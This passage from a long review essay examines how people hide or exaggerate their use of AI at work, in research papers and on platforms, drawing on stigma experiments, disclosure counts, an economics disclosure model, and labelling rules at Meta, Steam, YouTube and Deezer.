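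The participants all came from online samples and knew nothing else about the people they judged. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for someone with a long reputation for hard work. This could help explain why established staff can admit to AI use more comfortably than new ones, though the experiments did not test it.

### Paying to punish AI users

People can think poorly of AI users without acting on it. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured whether people would spend their own money to punish AI users.

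In the first phase, British participants earned up to £1 by counting small pictures in five grids. Some could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Later, 491 other people each received 40p, which they could spend to reduce the earnings of participants who had scored full marks. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p of the other person's bonus, and nobody gained from it.

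The researchers told the second group how many of the five answers came from the model. For some targets this was the true count, and for others it was the number the target had reported. The table shows the average share of the bonus that people destroyed.

| Answers taken from AI | True number | Number the target reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
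| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People destroyed about 36% of the bonus of those who relied on the model throughout and about 10% of the bonus of those who had no access to it, so AI use accounts for about 26 percentage points. Destroying 36p of somebody's bonus cost about 7p.

People who reported using no AI lost more than people the software showed had used none, but by less than two percentage points. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this gap to suspicion, because anyone who had used the model had a reason to deny it. The gap was statistically significant when they compared true and reported use directly, but people who reported no use did not lose significantly more than people without access to the model.

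People were suspicious of reports of zero AI use, but not nearly enough to make honesty cost less than lying. Someone who took all five answers from the model lost about 32p by admitting it, but would have lost only about 12p by falsely reporting zero. People punished a report of zero roughly as if they thought one in 14 such reports came from someone who had used AI for every answer. In a workplace, a liar could later be found out and punished, but this experiment had no such risk.

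Participants in the first phase also had to report a number and could not stay silent. A worker who hands in a report without mentioning AI probably arouses less suspicion than one who says that no AI helped. Counting pictures is an unusual job, since nobody needs the answer and effort is nearly the whole point. People may punish AI use less when a colleague uses it to finish work that they need.

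### Using less AI when someone is watching

Workers who fear the penalty can also stop using AI, much as European food companies dropped GM ingredients to avoid the label. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) observed this among 450 American freelancers he hired on Upwork to sort images. They gave their own answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist's evaluation helped decide which 30% of them would be offered the job again at double pay.

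Freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when they knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when they knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched. To look good, the second group switched less often, and its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1% for the first. They had no good reason to do this, because Almog told them that the evaluator would consider only expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had strong records did not help.

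Almog then asked the freelancers which of their qualities they wanted public feedback to emphasise. When the feedback would also show their AI use, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. They seem to have worried more about looking unable to decide for themselves than about looking lazy.

Their worry was reasonable. Almog hired some of the freelancers again and had them rate one another, with each person's pay depending partly on a partner's accuracy. They lowered a partner's rating slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer. They did this even though they had used the same tool for the same job and penalizing its use cost them money.

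### How many workers hide AI use

Surveys give very different answers because they ask about different things. The highest figure for plain concealment comes from global research by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 57% of employees admitted hiding their AI use and presenting the output as their own work. Redelinghuys (2026), in *Why your employees are lying about using AI*, insists that this means active deception. But KPMG's description could also fit an employee who sends an AI-drafted email without mentioning it, which few people would call a lie.

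TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’*, from September 2026, reports that nearly a third of AI users hide their use from their employer. This figure covers only concealment from employers, and workers can also present AI output as their own to clients and colleagues, so it does not show that concealment has fallen since the KPMG research.

Other surveys cover banned or unapproved tools. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. Deloitte's survey of 25,000 British workers, published in September, found that almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, or about 15% of the 63% who had used AI at work. Office workers use AI more than other workers, but this can hardly explain so large a gap,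 and the size of Deloitte's sample makes its lower figure more credible.

The Deloitte figure is weak evidence of stigma, despite the headline that workers hide AI use from their bosses. A worker can break a rule about tools openly, for example when a manager knows and does not care, or use an approved tool and hide it from colleagues.

People may also hide AI use from researchers. Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey. Software logs avoid this problem, and the data security firm Cyberhaven found that a third of employees at the companies it tracks accessed AI through personal accounts. But logs don't show why, and some employees may use personal accounts out of habit rather than to hide their AI use.

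In the same Deloitte survey, 63% of respondents worried that their manager might think AI could do their job, and Paul Lee, who ran the survey, said this contributes to a stigma. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, November 2026) also linked concealment by younger staff to a wish to keep their jobs. A worker with this fear might hide AI use even from a manager who admires it, because a manager who learns that a two-day task now takes an hour may decide the team needs fewer people.

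### Staff who exaggerate AI use

Other employers reward AI use, and some staff respond by exaggerating it. Amazon managers set a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week and tracked how many tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) each person used, according to The Decoder's *Tokenmaxxing spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the leaderboard. Amazon said officially that the numbers did not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that managers were looking at them. Workers call the practice "tokenmaxxing". Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers doing the same at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Meta's leaderboard awarded ranks such as "Token Legend" before the company discontinued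 it, according to IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*

Running an AI tool for no reason is a form of overclaiming. The record of tokens used is accurate, but it falsely implies that the tool helped. A manager would find it hard to prove that the employee lied, just as it is hard to prove that a company lied by adding "AI" to its name. Some employees go further. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported in November that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them, even when it slowed them down.

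The evidence that people exaggerate their AI use comes mostly from journalists' interviews at a few large technology companies, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. A company that ranks its engineers by token use also gives them an unusually strong reason to inflate the count.

### Hiding from colleagues and exaggerating to managers

The two kinds of dishonesty can exist in one office because managers and colleagues see different information. A usage dashboard shows a manager how much AI an employee used last month, but usually not which documents it went into. Colleagues read the documents but never see the dashboard. An employee can therefore run up a high token count and remove every trace of AI from a report without the manager or colleagues seeing anything that contradicts what they believe.

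The audiences also judge different things. A manager who has to show that the company is adopting AI wants high usage numbers. A colleague who compares workloads cares about effort, and may resent someone who got the same credit for less. One interviewee in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* said that older colleagues looked down on generative AI and told her to use books instead, so it was "best not to agitate them". *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* links this stigma to coworkers giving less help to colleagues who work with AI, and suggests that the stigma can persist in organisations that encourage AI use.

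*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of people's AI use. Some respondents would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they used AI, so the divide is not always between managers and colleagues. One lecturer would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who were "in love with AI", so enthusiasm for AI can also make people hide its failures. The survey had only 64 usable responses, mostly from heavy users whom the researchers reached through their own networks. It illustrates these pressures well but cannot show how often they occur.

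Wei and colleagues also found that some people were proud of their AI-assisted work but unwilling to disclose that they had used AI. Many preferred to explain what they had done themselves, because they feared that a simple label would take away their credit.

This secrecy hurts employers. Staff who hide how they use AI cannot teach one another, and managers learn little about what works from dashboards with inflated figures.

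### Whether familiarity reduces the penalty

Schilke and Reimann found that frequent AI users and people who knew AI well lost about as much trust in those who disclosed using it as other people did. This is evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause of the stigma. A positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust but did not remove it. In Almog's study, freelancers also penalised others for relying on a tool they had used themselves.

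Reif and colleagues found the opposite. The Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* summarises their result as a bias that disappears when evaluators use AI often. Niszczota and Grützner also found that punishment rose less steeply with the target's AI use when the punisher regularly used language models, although technical knowledge made no difference.

In an experiment by Gai and colleagues, 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated identical code. According to *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), they rated the code's author as 9% less competent if they believed that AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The ratings they gave fell by almost half a standard deviation (d = −0.46), while those given by adopters barely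 changed (d = −0.02).

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) then tested for the penalty at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. A note on each piece gave the author's job title and whether the author had used AI, and the researchers varied both at random.

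Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed (d = −0.07), and the margin of error ruled out a penalty as large as the one in China. But a senior job title raised the engineers' ratings of both the author and the identical code, so labels could influence their judgments.

The result has some weaknesses. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI statement. At least some had, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 comments on the other code. Others may have disbelieved the statement "did not use AI" because almost everyone around them used AI, which would also have shrunk the measured penalty. Microsoft was also one of the companies where Gergely reported staff inflating their AI use, and reviewers there had little reason to mark down something that managers rewarded.

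The conflicting results fit together better if people's reactions depend on their relationship to the person using AI as well as on their familiarity with AI. An engineer who uses AI for the same kind of code knows how much work remains after the AI has finished. A client or student may use AI every day and still feel they are paying for a person's attention. Schilke and Reimann tested many relationships like the client's or student's, which could explain why familiarity did not help. But they also tested legal analysts and hiring managers, and Almog's freelancers were judging people who did the same job as them, so this explanation is incomplete.

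Research on how people choose a doctor gives another reason to doubt that the penalty will fade everywhere. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for invented family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger people, which casts doubt on the idea that the stigma will disappear as older generations retire.

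## Reporting AI use in research papers

Researchers who admit to using AI face their colleagues' judgment, as office workers do. But most journals now ask authors for a written statement of whether they used AI, so anyone can count these statements and compare them with estimates of how much AI-written text the same journals receive.

### What journals ask for

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) issued guidelines that bar AI from being listed as an author and require researchers to declare its use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that in January 2025, 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on AI writing, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. *Artificial intelligence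 policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of the 97 neurology journals that mention AI require authors to disclose it.

Journals differ on how much AI use an author has to report. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells authors who are unsure to disclose. Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) asks authors to disclose only AI use that significantly affected a paper's substance, originality or reliability, and exempts minor copy editing. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) ask authors to describe AI used in the study in the methods and to disclose AI-written text in a closing sentence. The *American Economic Review* lets authors use AI to draft or edit if they briefly disclose it at submission, according to a summary by the software company BioRender.

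The editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* mostly expected authors to name the tool, say what they used it for and take responsibility for the result, but the editors often received less. One editor's journal suggests putting the disclosure statement in the methods section, but the editor could not remember ever seeing one there.

In August 2025, COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retracting a paper, according to Nair, writing for the publishing-services firm Enago.

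Some researchers think the rules already require too much. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would let authors decide whether to disclose AI help with writing. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* warns that requiring authors to collect and publish hundreds of prompts would lead some otherwise honest ones to say they had used no AI.

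### How many authors disclose

BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) counts their answers up to November of that year. The JAMA Network, another medical publisher, also asks every author about AI use. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) counts the replies from September 2023 to May 2025. The table also includes He and Bu's search of published papers from many fields and an audit of radiology papers, as cited in BaHammam's *The Transparency Paradox* (2025).

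| Papers | Number | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| Radiology papers in Elsevier journals | 1,998 | 1.7% |
| Published papers in many fields since 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1% |

The last figure, only 76 papers, is probably too low because He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements, while many journals want the statement in a separate section before the references. The BMJ and JAMA figures are more reliable because every author had to answer. The JAMA share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% during the period.

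These rates look very low beside surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers say they use AI, the range given in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), the published version of the BMJ study. But researchers who use AI may not use it for every paper, so this comparison overstates how much AI use goes undisclosed.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) offers a closer comparison because it screened manuscripts submitted to its own journals. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector found AI-generated text in 23% of 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of abstracts, but authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of all submissions. Even if every submission with a disclosure had a flagged abstract, authors disclosed nothing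 in three-quarters of the submissions with flagged abstracts, although the AACR requires disclosure.

The detector rarely raised false alarms, finding AI text in only 0.22% of abstracts from manuscripts submitted before ChatGPT existed. Most of the flagged authors in 2025 had therefore almost certainly used AI, and many of them had broken the publisher's rule.

### What detectors cannot show

A detector cannot show why a text looks AI-written. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish abstracts that AI had written from those it had translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI text in their papers, so much of that text may come from authors using AI to help with their English. Under a rule like Stanford Law Review's, some authors who used AI this way would have had nothing to disclose.

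Detectors also miss many users. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that by March 2025 a detector flagged 11.2% of papers in the journal JAMA Network Open, but only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used AI. If it also catches 40% of undisclosed users and wrongly flags at most 2.2% of other papers, then about 24% to 28% of the papers involved AI. The 2.2% limit is the highest monthly share of papers flagged before AI writing tools became popular. This estimate is rough because authors who disclose may use AI more or less heavily than those who don't.

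He and Bu put the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1 in early 2025. They estimated AI writing with a statistical method that works on large groups of papers but cannot judge a single one. They divided that estimate by the number of disclosure statements they found, so problems with either number also affect the ratio.

Their comparison of journals is more informative. AI writing grew equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. About 70% of journals had a policy, and those journals published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, so the policies did not visibly increase disclosure either. Some policies were introduced too recently to affect papers already in the publishing process.

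Researchers may also fail to disclose AI use because they are confused about the rules. BaHammam cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers in which 28% had used AI to edit a paper, and most of those had not disclosed it. About 90% thought such editing was acceptable, and 35% thought authors need not mention it. A researcher who sees AI editing as a better spell-checker may not disclose it, without meaning to hide anything.

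### What disclosure costs a researcher

BaHammam argues that researchers have good reason not to disclose AI use, because readers rated texts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew that AI had helped. He calls this a loss in "perceived manuscript quality", and Castellacci and colleagues repeat the figure with the same description, but the texts in the experiment were not research manuscripts.

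The figure comes from the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, in which 407 paid Americans wrote texts of only 200 to 250 words and 786 other people rated them. The 0.32-point loss was for essays on general topics, such as whether it is easier to stay healthy now than in the past. Raters who were confident in their own writing marked AI-assisted texts down the most. This could matter in science because reviewers are usually experienced writers, but they also have data, methods and references to judge.

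An experiment with research abstracts suggests a smaller penalty for AI language help. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) describes how Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues showed people abstracts with different disclosures. Abstracts written by a person and edited by AI scored highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI scored lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about who had written it.

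In the BMJ journals, 87% of the authors who disclosed AI use said they had used it to improve their writing, which seems to be the least risky use to disclose. But Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing AI translation may reveal to reviewers that the author is not a native English speaker, which can trigger a prejudice that existed before AI. They suggest hiding statements about language help until the review is over.

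### Common but uninformative statements in computer science

Disclosure is much more common in computer science than in medicine. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them report it in the text or on a checklist. The medical counts are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so some of the difference may be due to timing.

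The statements reveal little, however. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from one to five, how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks. The table compares some of the ratings with how often the ICLR statements mentioned each task.

| Task | Need to disclose (1–5) | Share of ICLR statements |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% |
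| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% |
| Editing text for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% |

Authors may use AI for editing more often than for other tasks. But editing is also the safest use to admit, and nearly half of the ICLR statements went on to list tasks the authors had not used AI for.

A statement that a language model only polished the writing and that the authors developed all the ideas appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authorship does not explain the repetition. A detector classified the statement as AI-generated. It may be true of all 95 papers, but it contains no details specific to any of them. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* calls this kind of disclosure "theatre".

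Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a standard template that would require authors to say whether they used AI to generate data, build theories or propose hypotheses, the three tasks that the study's respondents rated highest. Disclosing AI editing would be optional. Authors who used AI are less likely to answer "no" to a specific question by accident than to forget to disclose their use.

### Economics working papers

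Economists usually circulate a paper as a working paper before a journal publishes it. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) collected 56,585 working papers from January 2015 to October 2026. They came from 24 series, including those of central banks, universities and the National Bureau of Economic Research. He treats AI disclosure in these papers as largely voluntary, although some authors may disclose because a journal will ask for it later.

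Fourie used AI models to find papers in which authors said they had used generative AI to produce the paper, and to distinguish these from papers that only study AI. The table shows the share of papers with such a statement, counting only papers whose dates he had evidence for.

| Half-year | All series | Institutional series | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Early 2024 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
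| Early 2025 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Early 2026 | 11.4% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| July–October 2026 | 21.1% | 17.3% | 24.6% |

The last column is arXiv, an open repository where anyone in the field can post a paper. Its share of the sample grew, and its authors disclosed more, which explains part of the overall rise in disclosure. But disclosure also rose in the institutional series, from almost nothing to about one paper in six.

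The rise in disclosure does not show that economists mind AI less. In the first section's model, disclosure also increases when AI use spreads and readers start to suspect everyone, and Fourie cannot observe how many authors used AI without disclosing it.

About four in five of the disclosures he could classify reported coding, data work, literature search or analysis, alone or together with writing. At ICLR, nearly every statement mentioned editing and only one in six mentioned code. The disclosure rules may explain the difference. When a conference asks everyone for a statement, many light users reply that AI fixed their grammar, whereas authors who can choose whether to disclose may be more inclined to do so if they used AI for something substantial.

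Fourie also ran a detector on each paper's introduction and one later section. The table shows the 13,713 papers from 2023 onwards for which he had both results.

| | Reads like AI | Does not read like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authors disclose AI use | 137 | 855 |
| Authors do not | 1,002 | 11,719 |

Only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use read like AI, and about one in eight that read like AI disclosed it. The 137 papers that did both are only modestly more than the 82 or so expected if the two were unrelated. Using AI to write a data-cleaning script does not change how the introduction reads, and an author who used AI to polish the introduction may not think it worth mentioning. A publisher that used a detector to check disclosures would therefore miss most of the AI use that economists themselves report.

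Fourie then compared papers by the same economist. Those that disclosed AI use thanked 0.55 more research assistants by name (other papers averaged 0.83) and ran about five pages longer, mostly in the appendix. This pattern appeared only when the disclosed use was coding, data work or analysis. Disclosing AI use therefore doesn't usually mean that the economist did a quick job, although Reif and colleagues found that people judge AI users as lazier. The papers with AI may have been the more ambitious ones. Nearly all the evidence also comes from a few large series.

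### Sharing the stigma among co-authors

A team that writes "we used AI" does not say which of its members used it. Fourie's model starts from this ambiguity. Suppose one of a paper's n authors used AI and readers cannot tell who. If the team discloses, readers give each author a 1/n chance of being the user, so each bears only that fraction of the stigma s. If the team stays silent, readers still suspect AI use with probability r. Each author also pays a personal cost b for hiding the truth, such as a guilty conscience, and this cost does not shrink in a larger team. An author's net gain from disclosing is

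b − (s/n)(1 − r).

This is the first section's condition with the stigma divided by n and with b in place of the expected cost of exposure. Teams disclose if b is above some threshold t. Let π be the share of teams that use AI and F(t) the share of those whose b is below t, who therefore stay silent. If readers judge silence correctly, the threshold must satisfy

n × t × (1 − π + πF(t)) = s(1 − π).

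The left side grows with n and t, while the right side is fixed, so a larger team has a lower threshold and discloses more often. The table shows this for invented values, with s = 20, half of all teams using AI, and b spread evenly between 0 and 20. The last column gives Fourie's findings.

| Authors | Model: AI-using teams that disclose | Data: all papers that disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10.2% |
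| 2 | 63% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 74% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 79% | 6.5% |
| 5 (data: 5 or more) | 83% | 8.5% |

Only the direction of change can be compared between the two columns, because Fourie does not know which of the teams that disclosed no AI use had used it. Among papers with two or more authors, disclosure rises with the number of authors, as the model predicts. But single authors disclosed most often, which contradicts the model.

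When Fourie compared papers by the same economist, the difference in disclosure between solo and team papers disappeared. Economists who often write alone seem to disclose more for reasons other than working alone. Doubling the number of authors was associated with a 1.4 percentage point increase in disclosure, but the margin of error includes zero once he accounts for the small number of series in the data. The results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that co-authors share the stigma.

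These results do count against the simpler idea that each author independently decides whether to add a statement. If that were so, large teams would disclose far more often than small ones, but Fourie found only about an eighth of the expected increase. The statement looks more like a joint decision. In the BMJ journals, each additional author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%. The model would not predict this decrease, but it could happen if one cautious co-author can veto disclosure, as Fourie notes for teams that need everyone's agreement.

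The wording of the disclosures is some evidence of stigma. Slightly more than half of the economics disclosures included a reassurance that people had checked the AI's output or that AI had played only a limited role. Fourie's own statement has no such reassurance. In it, Fourie credits Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the drafting, Anthropic's Claude Fable with editing and managing the revision, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with help on the code.

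### Open credit to AI in mathematics

On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and named the model, 6.2 Astra. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

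Loi (2026) had argued a few months earlier, in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, that authors under-report AI use most in their most important work, because that is where they have the most credit to lose. The spanning-tree paper is a clear exception. Loi was writing about ethics, where philosophers disagree even about what makes an argument good. Readers who cannot settle whether such work is right may judge its author instead, whereas readers of a mathematics paper can check the proof.

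Being able to check results probably makes disclosure safer, but it can't be the whole explanation. Readers who verify a proof can rule out AI mistakes but may still worry that its authors did little, and the penalty that Reif and colleagues measured was partly about effort. Economists can often rerun one another's code too, yet most of their papers still don't mention AI use.

The fame of the tools may also encourage disclosure. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the field, so crediting AI connected a new result to news that many people were following. The label may have carried some prestige among theorists, but that prestige would fade quickly. In a post of 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he had almost forgotten an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu only days after it appeared, although it would have been one of the top results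 of 2025.

In the same post, Aaronson described such AI use as standard. If readers already assume that a theorist used AI, staying silent doesn't protect the theorist, as in the first section's model. Hiding it may also be riskier for theorists, because anyone can ask the same public model the same question and may get the same idea. Medical researchers also use AI widely, according to surveys, and few disclosed it, but those counts end in May 2025, and most of the use was for language, which nobody can reproduce this way.

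These explanations are hard to separate because checkable results, famous tools and wide use all arrived in theoretical computer science together. The papers that openly credit AI are also examples, not a count like Fourie's, and they leave out theorists who used AI without saying so. Fourie's economists offer a partial test because they have the same tools and their use is spreading, but their conclusions are harder to check than a proof. If wide use matters most, their disclosure rate should keep rising towards the theorists' level of openness. If checking matters most, it should level off well below that, except perhaps in papers that are mainly mathematics.

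## Platform rules and laws that require an AI label

Journals mostly have to take an author's word about AI use. Online platforms have more power because they control the page where the work appears. They can add a label themselves, choose where it goes and reduce the audience of anyone who leaves it off. Governments have begun to require labels too. A label's meaning depends on who applies it and what triggers it, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, learned in 2024.

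### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta's AI labels trace back to a video edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, with one moment looped so that he seemed to behave improperly. Meta left the clip up. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule, because Meta's policy then covered only AI alterations. In February 2024 the Board recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025).

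From May 2024, Meta put a "Made with AI" label on posts if the uploader said they had used AI or if the file contained certain technical markers. Editing software such as Adobe Photoshop adds these markers when a photographer uses one of its AI features, even for a small repair, so the label appeared on ordinary photographs. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash from photographers over mislabeling real photos* mentions a picture by the former White House photographer Pete Souza and one of an Indian cricket team's title win.

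Meanwhile, wholly synthetic pictures did not get the label if their generator had added no marker. In practice, "Made with AI" meant that a file contained a marker, but many viewers probably took it to mean that the scene was invented. Photographers had good reason to object, since using AI only as a tool had not reduced the penalty in the writing experiments.

On 1 July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info", as PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported. Meta kept the same criteria for applying the label, so the same photographs were still labelled. The new wording no longer falsely describes those photographs as made with AI, but it also no longer identifies synthetic pictures as AI-made. A viewer who does not tap on the label cannot tell whether AI removed a speck of dust or invented the whole scene.

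In September, Meta restored the distinction by moving the "AI info" label into the three-dot menu on posts that AI had only edited, while keeping it visible on posts that AI generated. Meta also tells viewers whether the label came from a marker or from the uploader, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). The change suited the photographers, but a real photograph in which AI has replaced half the crowd could count as edited and have its label hidden in the menu.

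Few people interact with the label. In 29 days of October 2024, Instagram displayed it more than a trillion times, and users tapped it or took some other action a little over 60 million times, about once per 16,000 displays. On Facebook the rate was about one in 15,000. Meta counts a view whenever the label loads on a screen, so many viewers may not have noticed it, and others may have understood it without tapping. Most viewers had only the label's two words to interpret.

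Meta treats advertisements separately. If an advertiser uses Meta's own AI tools and the result includes a photorealistic person, the label appears beside the word "Sponsored" rather than in the menu, according to Meta (2025). When it announced this, Meta was still working out how to label advertisements made with other companies' tools.

### Asking the developer

Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the Steam game store, has required developers to state on a form whether a game contains AI-generated content. Steam shows their answers on the game's page. The form separates AI material made in advance, such as art or recorded voices, from material generated during play.

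Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. Developers now have to disclose material made in advance with AI only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Coding assistants and similar tools need no disclosure, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. A studio that tries out ideas with an image generator and then has artists draw everything can leave the label off.

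Valve's narrower rule may have changed little in practice. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* suggests that Valve probably never enforced disclosure for tools that players do not see. It also compares the disclosure to the "Black Spot", the pirates' mark of doom in *Treasure Island*, because many players view it negatively. The narrower rule could make the label more damaging for games that still carry it. Under the old wording, a forgiving player could suppose that a programmer had used an AI assistant, but now the label should mean that the player will see, hear or read something AI made.

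Developers do not always apply the rule that way. The page for a remake of *Tomb Raider* carried an AI disclosure although its developer, Crystal Dynamics, said that the finished content would be "human-crafted". TagTeam's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* points out that, by that account, the game needed no disclosure. Perhaps the studio was being careful, like the exporters who put unnecessary origin stamps on matches. Players reacted angrily, and other studios may conclude that it is safer to read the rule narrowly.

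In July 2025, Totally Human Media, a games company, found AI disclosures on about 7% of all Steam games and about one in five of those released that year. A few months later, Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, which owns a rival store, argued that such labels make no sense for game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI.

Sweeney is right that a label covering any use of AI no longer helps anyone choose once every game has it, as with the GM labels on American cereal. Valve's narrower rule partly avoids this problem. Even if every studio writes code with AI, one game may have synthetic voices and another may have actors, and a label that distinguishes them is still useful. The harder problem is that Valve has to rely on developers to disclose their AI use truthfully.

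### Looking for AI without asking

YouTube also began by relying on creators, and since 2024 it has required them to disclose realistic content that they made or meaningfully altered with AI. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives examples such as a real person appearing to say something they never said, or a tornado approaching a real city. AI-generated music also counts if it is the main focus of the video. Creators do not have to disclose cartoons, beauty filters, clones of their own voice, or AI-written scripts.

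In May 2026, YouTube started adding the label automatically when a creator does not say whether they used AI and YouTube's software detects significant photorealistic AI use, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The label now appears directly below long videos and overlaid on short ones. For unrealistic or slightly altered videos, it appears only in the expanded description.

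A creator who thinks the software is wrong can usually remove the label by answering "No", but not if they used YouTube's own AI tools, YouTube's staff added the label after a review, or the file has C2PA metadata (a standard record of how a file was made) showing that it is fully AI-generated. YouTube says that a label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or earnings. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI use may lose the video or their place in the programme that pays them.

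The easiest lawful way to avoid the prominent label is to change the video. According to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*, musicians who experiment with AI visuals now have a reason to choose a stylised look over a photorealistic one. European food makers similarly changed their ingredients when a label threatened sales, but the musicians still use AI and give up only the realism.

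The streaming service Deezer runs its own detector on incoming music instead of relying on the uploader. It labels entirely AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that nearly 90,000 such tracks arrive each day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

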